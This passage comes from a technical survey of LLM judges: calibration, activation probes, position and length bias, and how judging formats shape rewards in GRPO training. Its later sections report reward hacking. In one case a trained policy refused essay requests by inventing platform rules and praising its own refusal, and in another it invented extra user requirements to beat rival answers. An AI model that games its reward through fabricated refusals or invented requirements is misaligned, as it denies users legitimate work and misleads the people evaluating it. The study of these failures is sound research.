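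The average calibration error hardly changed, however, at 0.235 for the stated numbers and 0.234 for the averaged ones. A finer number is useful for setting a threshold, but it can be just as overconfident. This may be because a model can be firmly committed to a wrong answer, as the title of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests.

### Reading the judge's internal activations

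An engineer with full access to a model can also use its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A *linear probe* uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict, for example, whether the judge's verdict is correct. Researchers choose the weights using examples with known answers and leave the judge unchanged.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* compared probes with expected scores and with the probability a judge gives to "yes" when asked whether an answer is good. It calls all three *latent judges*. One advantage is that they always give the same result for the same input. With ordinary random sampling, even the most consistent of 12 judges gave its most common rating only 70 to 80 percent of the time.

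On pairs of answers, expected scores and "yes" probabilities were on average 0 to 5 percentage points more accurate than ordinary ten-point ratings. Some of this advantage again came from ties in the ordinary ratings, which the researchers had to break at random. The "yes" probabilities matched graded human ratings less well because most were close to 0 or 1. Probes were most useful for models with poorly calibrated output probabilities.

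Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained probes to predict whether a verdict was correct, minimizing the Brier score of those predictions. The table shows the expected calibration error for a judge based on Llama 70B. The sampled probability is the share of ten runs that chose the same answer.

| Test pairs | Stated | Sampled | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, same source as the training data | 0.131 | 0.208 | 0.025 |
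| Human preference, same source as the training data | 0.121 | 0.226 | 0.047 |
| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.243 | 0.077 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.052 | 0.067 |

The probe was far better calibrated on the first three sets and used about a tenth of the computation that sampling did. It was less well calibrated on RewardBench, where the judge was usually right. A judge that always reports near certainty appears well calibrated on easy pairs, but the probe had learned to give less confident probabilities because it was trained on harder ones. A team that uses a probe on new material therefore has to check its calibration on that material.

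Probes can recover better verdicts as well as better confidence estimates. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) studied 50 open judges on the misleading pairs from LLMBar. Even after averaging over both orders of each pair, the judges agreed with human labels 45.6 percent of the time, while probes trained on their activations agreed 84.6 percent.

Part of the probes' 84.6 percent accuracy came from surface features such as length. The shorter answer is usually better in these pairs, and a formula that used only length was right 80 percent of the time. When the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probes' accuracy fell to 68.6 percent. That is still well above the 50.7 percent for probes trained on shuffled labels, so the activations did contain some information about quality that wasn't reflected in the verdicts.

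The gain from probes was largest on benchmarks where length strongly predicted the human label. On JudgeBench, where length was not a strong predictor, a probe was no better than averaging the judge's verdicts over both answer orders. Probes also gave no advantage on two tasks in which judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric. Probes seem to help mainly when a surface feature biases the judge's verdicts, and they require human labels and access to the model's internals.

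### Do probabilities resist position effects?

Reading a probability from the first token can exaggerate a position effect. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked five small open judges to compare pairs of answers in both orders and reply with a single character. On a set of difficult technical questions, the most probable first token from three Qwen3 judges was not a verdict in at least one of the two orders for 12 to 49 percent of pairs.

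A program can still compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" when the judge is likely to write something else, but the result means little. If "yes" has a probability of 0.02 and "no" has 0.005, the usual formula divides 0.02 by their sum, 0.025, and gives 80 percent. Probabilities of 0.72 and 0.18 also give 80 percent, but in the first case the judge had a 97.5 percent chance of writing something other than "yes" or "no".

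Across 924 pairs of this kind, swapping the answers changed the winner in 89.7 percent of cases when the researchers forced a verdict from the first token, and in 47.5 percent when they let the judge finish writing. In 827 of the 829 pairs where the winner changed under a forced verdict, the judge had favoured the first slot both times. Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point in seven of ten conditions, so measuring accuracy would usually not have revealed the problem.

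Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting how often the judge's first token is a verdict. A team can then use the first token when it is a verdict and let the judge write a full reply when it isn't, which avoided 85.5 percent of the writing in their experiments. This method is imperfect because up to 5.5 percent of judges' replies began with one verdict and ended with the other.

Averaging probabilities over both orders reduces the position effect but doubles the number of calls. A team might save some calls by swapping only the pairs on which the judge seems unsure. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested whether results from a single order can predict that a swap will change the verdict. A formula that combined stated confidence, token probabilities, answer lengths and the judge's choice had an AUROC of 0.78 for Qwen3-8B, but only 0.51 for Llama-3.1-8B, which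 is no better than guessing. Probes did better for all four judges, with AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.85, and still worked on a second benchmark without retraining. Shaik and colleagues didn't test how many calls selective swapping would save.

No one seems to have directly tested how much a judge's *stated* probability changes when the answers swap places. Landesberg's comparison measured calibration, not position effects. The test would be simple, because the probability that answer X is better should be the same in both orders.

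### Length and wording

Length affects comparisons even when they are scored with token probabilities. AlpacaEval calculates its win rate from the probabilities of a single token, and it still needed a length correction.

There also seems to be no direct test of whether harmless padding changes stated probabilities. The closest evidence comes from Kim and Kang, who gave models an answer and asked only how likely it was to be correct, which is much like judging. The models' stated confidence in a correct answer changed with its wording, for example when it used a different accepted name for the same thing. Their confidence also differed little between correct answers and plausible wrong ones.

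*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) studied how wording affects stated probabilities. Models read a short description of a scene and estimated the probability of a statement about it. They then estimated it again with an extra sentence that made the statement more or less likely. The prompt introduced this sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

Attributing the information to an unnamed person clearly reduced its influence in 13 of 15 model setups, by 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points. GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates moved an average of 25.3 points in the expected direction when the prompt presented the information as fact, and 19.9 points when it presented it as hearsay. The share that moved in the wrong direction rose from 9.2 to 11.7 percent. Giving hearsay less weight is reasonable, though the dataset doesn't specify how much less. The wrong-direction movements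 are harder to defend, because an unreliable source should make the estimate move less without reversing its direction.

When Jhang asked for five estimates with weights and averaged them, fewer answers were extreme (at most 5 or at least 95 percent). For Qwen3-8B, the share of extreme answers fell from 29.6 to 4.3 percent, but the average movement in the expected direction also fell, from 18.6 to 10.7 points, and movements in the wrong direction became more common. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the average movement in the expected direction fell by only 2.5 points. Moderate probabilities can look better calibrated even when the model has become less responsive to evidence.

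The study tested everyday inferences rather than judging, and it didn't vary order or length. It also didn't test presuppositions, since both versions stated the evidence openly. For a judge, the closest equivalent would be comparing "The Earth is not closest to the Sun in July" with "Someone said that the Earth is not closest to the Sun in July". It would take a separate experiment to test how a judge responds to "How likely is the error to mislead a reader?" when there is no error.

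### Finer resolution is not lower bias

A more precise number can make a biased judge less accurate. Padding might put the worse of two answers slightly ahead. If their rounded scores tie, a random choice picks the better answer half the time. Expected scores preserve the small difference, so the worse answer wins every time.

Removing the bias is therefore a separate task. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026), for example, starts with expected scores and then tries to correct them. Removing a bias may not improve the verdicts, though. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the part of judges' activations that carried length bias, their measure of the bias went from 0.41 to −0.11 (a slight preference for shorter answers), but the judges' agreement with human labels did not change.

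A judge can be well calibrated overall and still be biased. Suppose it gives each of 100 long answers and 100 short ones an 80 percent chance of being correct, and 70 of the long answers and 90 of the short ones are correct. Overall, 160 of 200 are correct, so the judge looks perfectly calibrated, although it overrates long answers by 10 percentage points and underrates short ones by 10. A team can find this error by measuring calibration separately for long and short answers. For comparisons, it can also measure calibration separately for answers shown first and second.

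## From verdicts to rewards: how the format shapes the trained model

Calibration matters to a person who reads a judge's probabilities, but a training algorithm uses them to reward an answer for scoring higher than other answers to the same prompt. Training therefore depends on which differences between answers the reward preserves, and the format partly determines this.

### From preferences to a reward model

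A comparison names a winner but gives no score. To get one, developers can train a *reward model*, which reads a single answer and outputs a number. According to Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Arrow*, early reward models typically learned from preferences with methods based on the Bradley–Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the model gives two answers the scores *r<sub>A</sub>* and *r<sub>B</sub>*, the formula predicts

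$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \text{logistic}(r_A - r_B)$$

Suppose the model gives the seasons answer a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, which means a predicted 73 percent chance that the judge prefers the seasons answer. Training then shifts the scores in favour of the answer the judge picks, in proportion to the probability the model gave the other answer. If the judge picks the seasons answer, the step is proportional to 0.27. If it picks B, the step is proportional to 0.73, almost three times as large, and brings the two scores closer together.

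Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, so a score alone doesn't show whether an answer is good. The formula also doesn't account for why an answer won. If the judge picks longer answers because of their length, the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores and passes the bias on to the policy. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, warn that reward models trained on preferences tend to overfit length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases.

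### Rewards within a group

An algorithm can also use the judge's verdicts directly, without a reward model. GRPO, short for *group relative policy optimization*, turns the reward *r<sub>i</sub>* of each answer in a prompt's group into an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

Here *r̄* is the mean of the group's rewards and *s<sub>r</sub>* is their standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable.

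Zhang and colleagues, who used GRPO in their experiments on critique order, give an example in which six of eight answers get a reward of 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0. The mean is 0.675 and the standard deviation is 0.28, so the six answers each have an advantage of 0.44, and the other two have advantages of −0.27 and −2.40. Training strongly discourages the worst answer but treats the six tied answers alike, even if one of them is much better. If all eight answers score 0.8, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

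Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, a group with four answers at 0.80 and four at 0.81 gets the same advantages as one with four at 0 and four at 1. An accidental difference in scores can therefore count as much as an important one, and a format that breaks ties at random adds noise to training.

The table shows common ways to turn a judge's output into rewards for eight answers, with a rubric of four criteria where the method requires one.

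| Judge's output | Reward for one answer | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | The score, or its expected value | 8 |
| True or False, one criterion per call | Share of the weighted points | 32 |
| True or False, all criteria in one call | Share of the weighted points | 8 |
| Winner of every pair | Share of comparisons won | 28 |
| Comparison with one answer from the group | Margin over that answer | 7 |
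| Winner of every pair on each criterion | Combination of win rates | 112 |

An open critique needs a further verdict before GRPO can use it, but it can also improve an answer without any training. Zhang and colleagues had a judge write feedback on an answer and had the policy revise the answer once. This raised the average score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points.

### Criteria give a preference, but a preference doesn't give criteria

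Anyone who knows which criteria two answers meet can add up the points to see which answer scores higher. For example, the corrected copy of the seasons answer beat the original by 12 points to 8 on criteria worth 5, 3 and 4 points. But knowing only which answer scored higher isn't enough to work out which criteria each one meets.

Now suppose we know only that the copy won. Each answer can pass or fail three criteria in eight ways, so the pair has 64 combinations. The copy has the higher total in 28 of them, including some in which it never names the axis. A developer can't tell from the verdict which of the 28 is true, and so can't tell what to fix.

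Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this argument in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* to justify judging each criterion separately. They trained a linear probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model to predict GPT-4o's verdicts on single criteria. When they added up the probe's scores for each answer, the totals favoured the same answer as GPT-4o's totals in 92 percent of untied pairs on one dataset and 89 percent on another.

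Preferences can still help train a judge that uses criteria. In Rubric-Arrow, one model writes a rubric and another applies it to each answer separately. Both models earn rewards when the answer people preferred gets the higher total. But wrong verdicts on individual criteria can also add up to the right winner. Jiang and colleagues first had to train the judge on criterion verdicts from GPT-5-mini.

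### Finer ratings and batched criteria

Zhang and colleagues tested whether finer-grained verdicts make better rewards. The judge either marked each criterion True or False or rated from 0 to 10 how well the answer met it. Ratings produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons: seven of the eight with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, but only three of the eight with the weaker Qwen2.5-3B. With GPT-OSS-20B, the average test score was 0.352 for True/False marks and 0.363 for ratings. In a check with a larger policy, ratings did better in three of four comparisons.

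The likely reason is that ratings broke ties. They lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and in seven of the eight, fewer groups had rewards that were all identical.

With ratings instead of True or False verdicts, the stronger judge became less accurate in all four settings, although these were the settings where ratings helped training most. The weaker judge became more accurate in three of four settings, but the policies it trained were hardly better. The accuracy comparison is imperfect, because the study scored a True or False verdict as either right or wrong but counted a rating one point away from the reference as 90 percent right. The same scoring makes ratings look more stable when the judge judges the same item again, since a change from 6 to 5 counts as a much smaller change than one from True to False.

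A judge can also give finer rewards without a rating scale. Jiang and colleagues replace each True or False with the probability of "true" minus the probability of "false". Two answers that both pass a criterion, with probabilities of 95 and 70 percent, then earn 0.90 and 0.40 instead of tying. They also report that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite identified the preferred answer 42.1 percent of the time on average when it used rubrics to give plain True or False verdicts on one answer at a time, compared with 71.3 percent when it used rubrics to compare the answers. The result below 50 percent suggests that the test counted ties as errors.

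**Batching**, or checking all the criteria in one call, produced the better policy in only six of Zhang and colleagues' 16 comparisons. The weaker judge marked more criteria as True when it checked them together, especially those early in the list. For one policy trained on science questions, the tie rate rose from 26 to 64 percent, and the share of groups with identical rewards rose from 3 to 34 percent.

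The policy's performance fell less than these figures suggest. A third of its groups provided no training signal, yet its score on the science test set dropped only from 0.516 to 0.494. Batching made little difference with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, and with the larger policy, batched and separate calls each did better in two comparisons. Batching is probably safe with a strong judge, but a team with a weak one should check how many groups tie.

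### A more accurate judge can train a worse policy

Xie and colleagues found a clearer gap between how well a judge evaluates answers and how useful it is for training. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B on science questions and changed only the judge. Four judges were linear probes on models of different sizes, and the fifth wrote its verdicts as text. For each judge, the table shows its agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers (macro-F1) and the score GPT-4o gave the policy trained with that judge. The untrained policy scored 0.232.

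| Judge | Agreement on fixed answers | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B written verdict | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The most accurate judge trained the worst policy, and the least accurate one trained the second best. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave many answers nearly the maximum reward, which left GRPO little variation to learn from. An accuracy test on fixed answers wouldn't reveal this, because it doesn't measure whether the judge can rank eight similar answers from one policy.

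The figures come from one policy on one task, and the probes used in training were fitted on fewer examples than those in the accuracy test. GPT-4o both labelled the probes' training data and graded the policies, which favours probes over written verdicts. In a blind check, members of the research team preferred the answers of the policy trained with the 1.7B probe to the untrained model's in 72 of 100 cases, so the improvement from training was at least partly real.

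A judge's accuracy can also differ from its value for training, because some mistakes affect one more than the other. A judge that is equally lenient with every answer is less accurate, but its leniency does GRPO little harm. A rarer error that always favours the same trick barely lowers accuracy, but training on it makes the trick more common.

### Rubrics against a single rating

Gunjal and colleagues ran the most direct test of rubrics against absolute scoring as a reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on either about 20,000 medical prompts or about 20,000 science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the baseline, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 without further guidance. In two other versions, it used a rubric that a stronger model had written for each prompt from a reference answer. In one of these, the judge checked each criterion separately and a program added up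 the points. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10.

A single absolute rating with the rubric in view worked best. Compared with the unguided rating, it improved the score on HealthBench by up to 31 percent and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7 percent. These gains are relative, so a 7 percent gain would raise an accuracy of 35 percent to about 37.5 percent. In RAND's comparison of judges with expert graders, a single guided score also did better than adding up separate verdicts.

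A second experiment helps separate the effect of the rubric from the effect of the information it contains. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| What guided the judge's rating | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric that a model wrote without the reference | 32.0 |
| A rubric that a model wrote from the reference | 35.9 |
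| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8 |

Showing the judge a reference answer without any rubric achieved about two thirds of the improvement. The rubric itself also seems to help, even without a stronger model to write it. When Qwen-7B-Instruct, a small model, wrote the rubrics without a reference, the trained policy still scored 31.9, apparently because having to consider specific requirements improved the judge's ratings.

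HealthBench favours policies trained with rubrics because it also grades with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini both rewarded and graded the policies. A policy that had learned to satisfy checklists, or this judge, would score well even if its answers had not improved. GPQA has known correct answers, so the smaller gain there is better evidence that the policy learned something general. Removing the criteria that described faults left the HealthBench score at 37.2. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this is because models are bad at predicting which faults will occur.

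### What policies learn from reasoning judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied whether a judge that reasons before its verdict gives a better reward. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some gave the score immediately, and others reasoned first. Each judge's expected score was then used as the reward for training policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In the table, "distilled" means the judge also learned from the reference judge's written reasoning.

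| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's scores for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Fell late in training |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric | 0.897 | Fell late in training |
| 8B, reasoning, not distilled | 0.860 | Stayed well below the training judge's |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 0.859 | Very high |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 0.893 | Very high |

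The 14B judge with a rubric agreed most with the reference judge, but policies trained with it still ended up reward hacking. Policies trained with the distilled 4B judge kept improving according to the reference judge, although the two judges agreed less. Longer reasoning also helped. A judge that averaged 43 tokens of reasoning led to more severe hacking than one that averaged 200, and neither did as well as a judge that averaged 982.

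The researchers read the answers and found that the Llama-3.1-8B policy had learned to cheat. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it refused and claimed that platform rules prohibited writing essays. It then wrote a line announcing the end of the response, followed by praise for its refusal and an invented rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. All 100 outputs they inspected used this strategy. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to target the trick didn't stop it.

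The very high scores therefore don't show that reasoning judges prevent reward hacking. More likely, distillation gave the small judge some of the reference judge's weaknesses, so a trick that worked on one also worked on the other. Models trained with the weaker judges had learned tricks that the reference judge could detect.

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with comparisons, rewarding each answer by the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. Training took about six times as long. The reference judge again favoured only the policy trained with a reasoning judge, but that policy had learned a different way to cheat. It added requirements to the user's request that its own answer already met, so that a competing answer seemed to have ignored them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as real. The format seems to have shaped what the policy exploited, since an invented requirement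 is useful mainly against a rival answer, whereas an invented ban can justify a refusal that is judged on its own.

### Combining comparisons with criteria

Comparisons reveal differences that separate scores miss, and criteria show what the differences are. Three recent methods try to get both benefits.

**OnlineRubrics**, a method from *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), uses comparisons to add criteria to a rubric that people wrote before training. At each step, a model compares answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier version and turns the important differences into new criteria. A judge then grades each answer separately on the longer rubric. For example, a rubric for a question about detecting carbon dioxide may reward only the mention of limewater turning milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about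 acids gets full marks until a comparison leads to a criterion against irrelevant material.

The table compares this method with the human-written rubric alone and with a version that derived new criteria from one answer at a time. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was the policy in every case.

| Test | Human rubric only | New criteria from single answers | New criteria from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own rubrics | 61.0 | 62.9 | 63.2 |
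| AlpacaEval win rate | 46.4 | 48.1 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 28.0 | 29.4 | 30.4 |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 52.4 | 51.1 | 56.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond accuracy | 36.2 | 33.6 | 38.1 |

Criteria from comparisons did best on every test, including GPQA, which doesn't depend on a judge's preference. But correcting for length reduced the AlpacaEval gain over the human rubric from 8.6 to 2.4 points, so longer answers may explain much of the higher win rate.

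**OpenRS**, described in *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), writes new criteria for each pair of answers. The judge first lists how the two answers differ, then chooses weighted criteria that fit those differences and gives a verdict from −2 to 2 on each. A program averages the verdicts. During training, the judge compares each answer with one picked at random from the same group, instead of comparing every pair. Programs separately check requirements such as word counts.

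Policies trained this way averaged 71.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 69.4 when the judge scored answers separately under the same principles and 68.4 with an ordinary reward model. More than half of the 1.9-point advantage over separate scoring came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, where the score rose from 49.4 to 54.4. On IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow instructions, the gain was 0.3 points, and on EQ-Bench the score fell slightly, from 81.6 to 81.2.

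**MatrixReward** compares every pair of answers on every criterion. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, record how often each answer wins on each criterion. They give more weight to criteria that separate the current answers and less to criteria that duplicate others, then combine these weights with the rubric's original ones. The best and worst results on each criterion define an ideal profile and a worst profile. If an answer's distances from these are *D*<sup>+</sup> and *D*<sup>−</sup>, its reward for quality is

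$$r = \frac{D^-}{D^+ + D^-}$$

In a weighted average, a large gain on one criterion can fully offset a loss on another. A distance uses squared gaps, so one large shortfall adds more to it than several small ones with the same total. Replacing the distance with a weighted average lowered the average benchmark score from 63.0 to 59.8.

Among competing methods, the best one based on comparisons scored 61.8 and the best one based on separate scoring got 56.1. MatrixReward used about 29 times as many judge tokens as separate scoring. Asking the judge about all the criteria in one call per pair cut MatrixReward's token use by 74 percent and still scored 62.2, which is probably the better tradeoff.

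### When the evaluation shares the training format

MatrixReward's large advantage over separate scores depends on how the benchmark judges answers. It beat standard GRPO with one score per answer by 21.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 8.2 on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares answers. Its lead was only 1.7 points on WritingBench, which scores each text separately, and the same on WildBench, which supports both formats. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B judged the answers both in training and in all four evaluations.

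Training with comparisons may therefore teach a policy partly to win comparisons, just as training with rubrics may teach it to satisfy rubrics. Another explanation is that comparisons are more sensitive than scores, since a small improvement can decide many comparisons while barely changing a score. Having people compare the same answers would help distinguish these explanations, because people should also prefer a real improvement but not a trick that works only on the judge.

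Changing the format and the judge isn't always enough to expose a trick. Liu and colleagues' Llama policy learned to cheat from scores given to each answer separately. When GPT-4.1 instead compared the policy's answers with a baseline's on Arena-Hard's creative writing tasks, the policy won about 90 percent of the time, which placed it above Gemini 2.5. Yet the researchers could tell just by reading the answers that the policy was refusing to write.
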